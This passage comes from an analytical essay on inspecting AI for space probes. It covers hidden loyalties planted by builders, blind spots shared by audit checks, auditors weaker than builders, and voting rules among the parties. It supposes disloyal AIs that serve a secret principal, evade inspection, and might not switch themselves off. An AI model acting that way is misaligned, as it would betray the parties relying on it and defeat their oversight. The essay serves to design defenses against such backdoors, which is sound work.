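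These experiments don't measure the blind spot in the parties' own checks. But some parts of an inspection are hard too, and a loyalty that concerns only one moon may escape both swap tests and white-box tools. The students also made their mistakes by accident, whereas a builder can study the checks in advance, so 10% could easily be too low.

The parties can partly measure how much the checks' blind spots overlap by making test models with many kinds of known loyalty and counting how many get past all three checks. If each check misses 20% of the models and the checks are independent, 0.8% should get through. If 5% do, the checks share a blind spot, and inspectors can examine the models that got through to see what they have in common. This test covers only the kinds of loyalty the inspectors thought to plant.

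### One design or ten

A fleet of probes raises the same question about the AIs themselves. Suppose the parties send out 1,000 probes, and any design that passes inspection still has a 0.56% chance of a hidden loyalty. If all the probes carry the same AI, there is a 0.56% chance that all 1,000 are disloyal. If the parties use ten separately developed designs on 100 probes each, the chance that at least one design is flawed is

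1 − (1 − 0.0056)^10 ≈ 5.5%.

On average, 5.6 probes are disloyal either way. The choice therefore depends on how many disloyal probes it takes to cause a disaster.

| Outcome | One design | Ten independent designs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one disloyal probe | 0.56% | 5.5% |
| At least 200 disloyal probes | 0.56% | 0.14% |
| All 1,000 disloyal | 0.56% | Practically zero |

Forethought describes the same trade-off for its nightwatchmen. If they are all identical, one bug affects every settled star, but varying them makes it more likely that one is flawed and lets a star system go rogue. A single design is safer if one rogue system could destroy everything within reach, for example by triggering vacuum decay. A builder who wants to own the stars has little reason to destroy them, so several designs are probably better protection against a hidden loyalty. A builder who had corrupted one of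 ten designs would control only a tenth of the probes, as long as the others could defend their own stars.

This holds only if the designs are independent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that a wide variety of AI systems could be disloyal because the same disloyal AI researchers designed them. Seemingly different systems could also come from one disloyal model that developers adapted in different ways.

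Inspecting every design with the same checks can also make their risks correlated. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the checks can't detect a hidden loyalty in any of the ten designs. After ten clean inspections, the chance that at least one design is flawed rises only slightly, to 6.6%, but the chance that two or more are flawed rises from 0.14% to about 1.3%. The parties would do better to inspect different designs with different tools and teams.

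None of these figures comes close to Forethought's standard of far fewer than one expected failure. If copies of one AI guard 10^15 star systems, a 0.56% risk means more than five trillion expected failures. In theory, twenty independent checks that each catch 80% of hidden loyalties would bring that number below one, but the chance that the checks share a blind spot would also have to be below about one in 50 trillion.

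Nobody could show by testing that a probe's AI meets Forethought's standard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of life-critical software, and that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rates are extremely low. Proofs might meet the standard for the few orders that a verified gate controls. For everything else, the parties have to accept a weaker standard or not launch.

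Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people have settled every star they can reach, ideally after the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. This would limit how long a flaw could do damage, but a disloyal AI might not switch itself off.

### Whether planted loyalties are easier to catch than accidents

Dave Banerjee, who wrote *AI Integrity* with Aarne, argues that hidden loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. If he is right, the parties could use more optimistic inputs. But he is writing about AI companies, and some of his reasons are weaker for a probe that rivals build together.

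Few people are plausible principals, so inspectors can test for each of them, whereas nobody can list all the forms that accidental misalignment might take. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 more if inspectors include everyone with access to the training systems. Testing 2,000 principals with 1,000 pairs of disputes each would take four million rulings, which would be feasible for the mission. But inspectors would still have to guess the activation condition, and the list leaves out principals that don't exist yet.

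Banerjee also expects that if one company's AI secretly serves somebody, its competitors' AIs probably don't serve the same person, so they can check its work. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, could affect all of them at once if alignment is hard for everybody. For a probe, this favors commissioning several AIs from rival developers. Even if two of three were disloyal, they would probably serve different principals and would rarely have a reason to vote together. If the parties pool their data and tools to train one AI, they lose this protection. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, in which case nobody else's AI may be good enough to check its work.

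Several of his other reasons hold only if somebody planted the loyalty. Inspectors can plant loyalties in their own test models to learn what traces those loyalties leave, though he claims only that this might work. They can also read the instructions that a developer's staff give to AI systems that do research. The parties to a probe could require every builder to provide these records, but they would have no records of work done before they joined.

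If inspectors find a hidden loyalty and trace it to whoever planted it, they can exclude the culprit and retrain the AI with more confidence. With a probe, this is possible only before launch, and the parties can't easily exclude a state, especially one that is paying for half the mission.

Banerjee calls defending against hidden loyalties "strictly easier" than defending against accidental misalignment. That seems too strong for a probe, because a builder who plants a loyalty can prepare for the inspection, while accidental misalignment involves no such planning. The parties would have to look for accidental misalignment anyway.

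### Whom the inspectors answer to

An 80% detection rate means little if the inspectors are much less capable than the builder. Davidson and colleagues warn that auditors may miss a hidden loyalty because their own AI is weaker than the leading company's, or because the company gives them too little access to the model and its training data. They cite an estimated 40% chance that, once AI systems take over AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress within four months. At that pace, a builder four months ahead of its auditors would have far more capable AI than they do.

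If the parties freeze the probe's weights and publish a hash of them, the auditors can catch up, because they can keep applying newer tools to a model the builder can no longer improve. After a few years, they may be using AI systems far more capable than those that helped build it. The builder will probably complain that the probe's AI is becoming outdated, but if it supplies a newer one, the inspection has to start again.

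The builder might offer its own best AI for the audit instead. This would be risky because whoever planted a loyalty in the probe AI could have planted the same one in the auditor. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and the parties could do the same for their auditing tools. They could still use the builder's AI to look for signs of a hidden loyalty, as long as other tools confirm what it finds and nobody treats a lack of findings as evidence that the probe AI is safe. They should also try each auditing AI on test models that are loyal to that auditing AI's maker.

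Inspectors may also not want to find a particular loyalty. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe this problem in the United States, where every institution in a position to test leading AI models belongs to the executive branch. These institutions have good reason to look for loyalties to AI companies or foreign states, but not to the executive itself. The executive also has power over the companies. It controls export licences for chips, can bring antitrust cases, and in 2025 signed agreements with four AI developers worth up to $200 million each. A company might therefore bias a model in the executive's favour without being asked. Dillingham and colleagues propose a technical team that reports to Congress instead, and they encourage independent researchers to audit commercial models in the meantime.

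Rivalry between the ten parties helps, because nine of them want to know if the AI favours the tenth. It doesn't help if the principal has influence over most of the teams, as a company might if it supplied chips to seven of the parties, or if everyone has spent thirty years and a fortune on the mission and wants it to launch. The parties could therefore pay an outside team a large reward for any hidden loyalty it finds, whoever the principal is, and let it publish without asking their permission.

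A party may also falsely claim to have found a hidden loyalty, perhaps to delay the launch while it finishes its own probe or to bargain for a larger share. Even honest inspectors will raise false alarms. Suppose one of the checks in the first example wrongly flags 5% of sound AIs. In 100,000 missions, it flags 4,000 disloyal AIs and 4,750 sound ones, so more than half of its alarms are false.

The parties can deal with most false accusations by requiring evidence that others can reproduce. If the model's answers are exactly repeatable, an accuser can publish the two versions of a dispute, and every other party can run them on its own copy of the weights. For a claim about the model's internal activity, the accuser would also have to publish the classifier and the data behind it. Everyone could then agree on what the model did, even if they disagreed about why. Fining a party for every mistaken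 accusation would discourage honest accusations.

### Unanimity, majority or veto

Some suspicions will remain that nobody can prove or dismiss, so the parties need a voting rule. Suppose the builder always votes to launch, and each of the other nine parties relies on its own team of inspectors, which objects to a disloyal AI 30% of the time and to a sound one 5% of the time. These figures are again illustrative, and the table assumes the teams judge independently.

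| Objections needed to stop the launch | Chance of stopping a disloyal AI | Chance of stopping a sound AI |
|---|---|---|
| One (unanimity) | 96% | 37% |
| Two | 80% | 7% |
| Three | 54% | 0.8% |
| Five (simple majority) | 10% | 0.003% |

A simple majority lets most disloyal AIs through, because each team has only a 30% chance of noticing a hidden loyalty, and five of the nine will rarely notice the same one. It also allows a builder with five allies to launch whatever the other four parties have found. Unanimity stops nearly all disloyal AIs, but it also stops more than a third of the sound ones, and any party can refuse to sign until it gets a better deal. The gap between the rules is probably smaller than the table shows. If the nine teams use the same tools, they will tend to miss the same loyalties, and unanimity will stop fewer disloyal AIs.

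A veto has one advantage over a unanimity rule, which is that a party must object to block the launch and can be made to give reasons. Under unanimity, a party can block the launch by staying silent, and a state that has collapsed would block it because it can't vote. The parties could also let each veto expire. For example, one party could stop the launch for a year while others investigate, but a second year would need the support of two more parties. That would give a party with an honest suspicion a year to find evidence for it, and keep any party from prolonging the delay alone.

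The agreement could let one reproducible violation of neutrality block the launch until the builder retrains the model, however many parties want to go ahead. The parties could vote on unproven suspicions, with two or three objections being enough to block the launch. Votes should be secret and simultaneous, because otherwise a party that depends on the builder for money or chips may be afraid to object.

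None of these rules binds a builder that can leave the agreement. If the other parties reject its AI, a builder that can afford its own probe might launch the same AI without them. A veto therefore does little unless the agreement also stops the parties from launching alone.

### What a year of waiting costs

If a sound AI can fail the vote, the parties need to know how much they lose by inspecting for longer. The universe is expanding, so every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) puts the relative loss at about one part in five billion per year.

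In the first example, a 0.56% risk of a hidden loyalty remains. If a hidden loyalty would make the other parties lose half of what they could gain from space, another illustrative figure, their expected loss is 0.28%. This equals the share of galaxies lost in 14 million years of waiting. If another century of inspection halved the risk, the parties would gain 70,000 times as much as they lost by waiting. Even if a hidden loyalty reduced their possible gains by only 1%, they would still gain 1,400 times as much as they lost by waiting.

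But losing receding galaxies may be the smallest harm from waiting. A disaster might destroy civilisation in the solar system before anyone settles another star. If the chance of that were one in a thousand each year, we would lose up to 0.1% of everything by delaying a year. Halving the risk of a hidden loyalty, which is worth 0.14%, would then justify less than a year and a half of extra inspection. People alive now may also never see the benefits of a mission that leaves in a century.

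A rival outside the agreement might launch first. If the chance of this is 1% a year, it is about 10% over a decade. The rival's AI would have passed no inspection, and its probes could reach the best stars years ahead. Given that risk, the parties might reasonably launch an AI that still worried them a little. They would be wiser to try bringing the rival into the agreement first, since a rule against early launches makes every other check easier.

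Forethought also thinks it may be worth delaying the first probes, to allow enough time for reflection before settling the nightwatchman's rules and to learn what dangers it has to guard against. In the meantime, the parties could send out slow probes that can't copy themselves, which Forethought's proposal exempts, to get practice and learn something about nearby stars.

The parties still need a rule for when to stop inspecting, because better tools will always be a few years away and anyone who wants to block the mission can ask to wait for them. They could agree beforehand that the launch goes ahead after, say, five years in which new tools and new teams have found nothing in the frozen model. Each extra year of inspection should have a chance of changing the decision. If the inspectors only repeat checks with the same blind spot, the risk stays close to 0.5% and the parties learn almost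 nothing from the delay.
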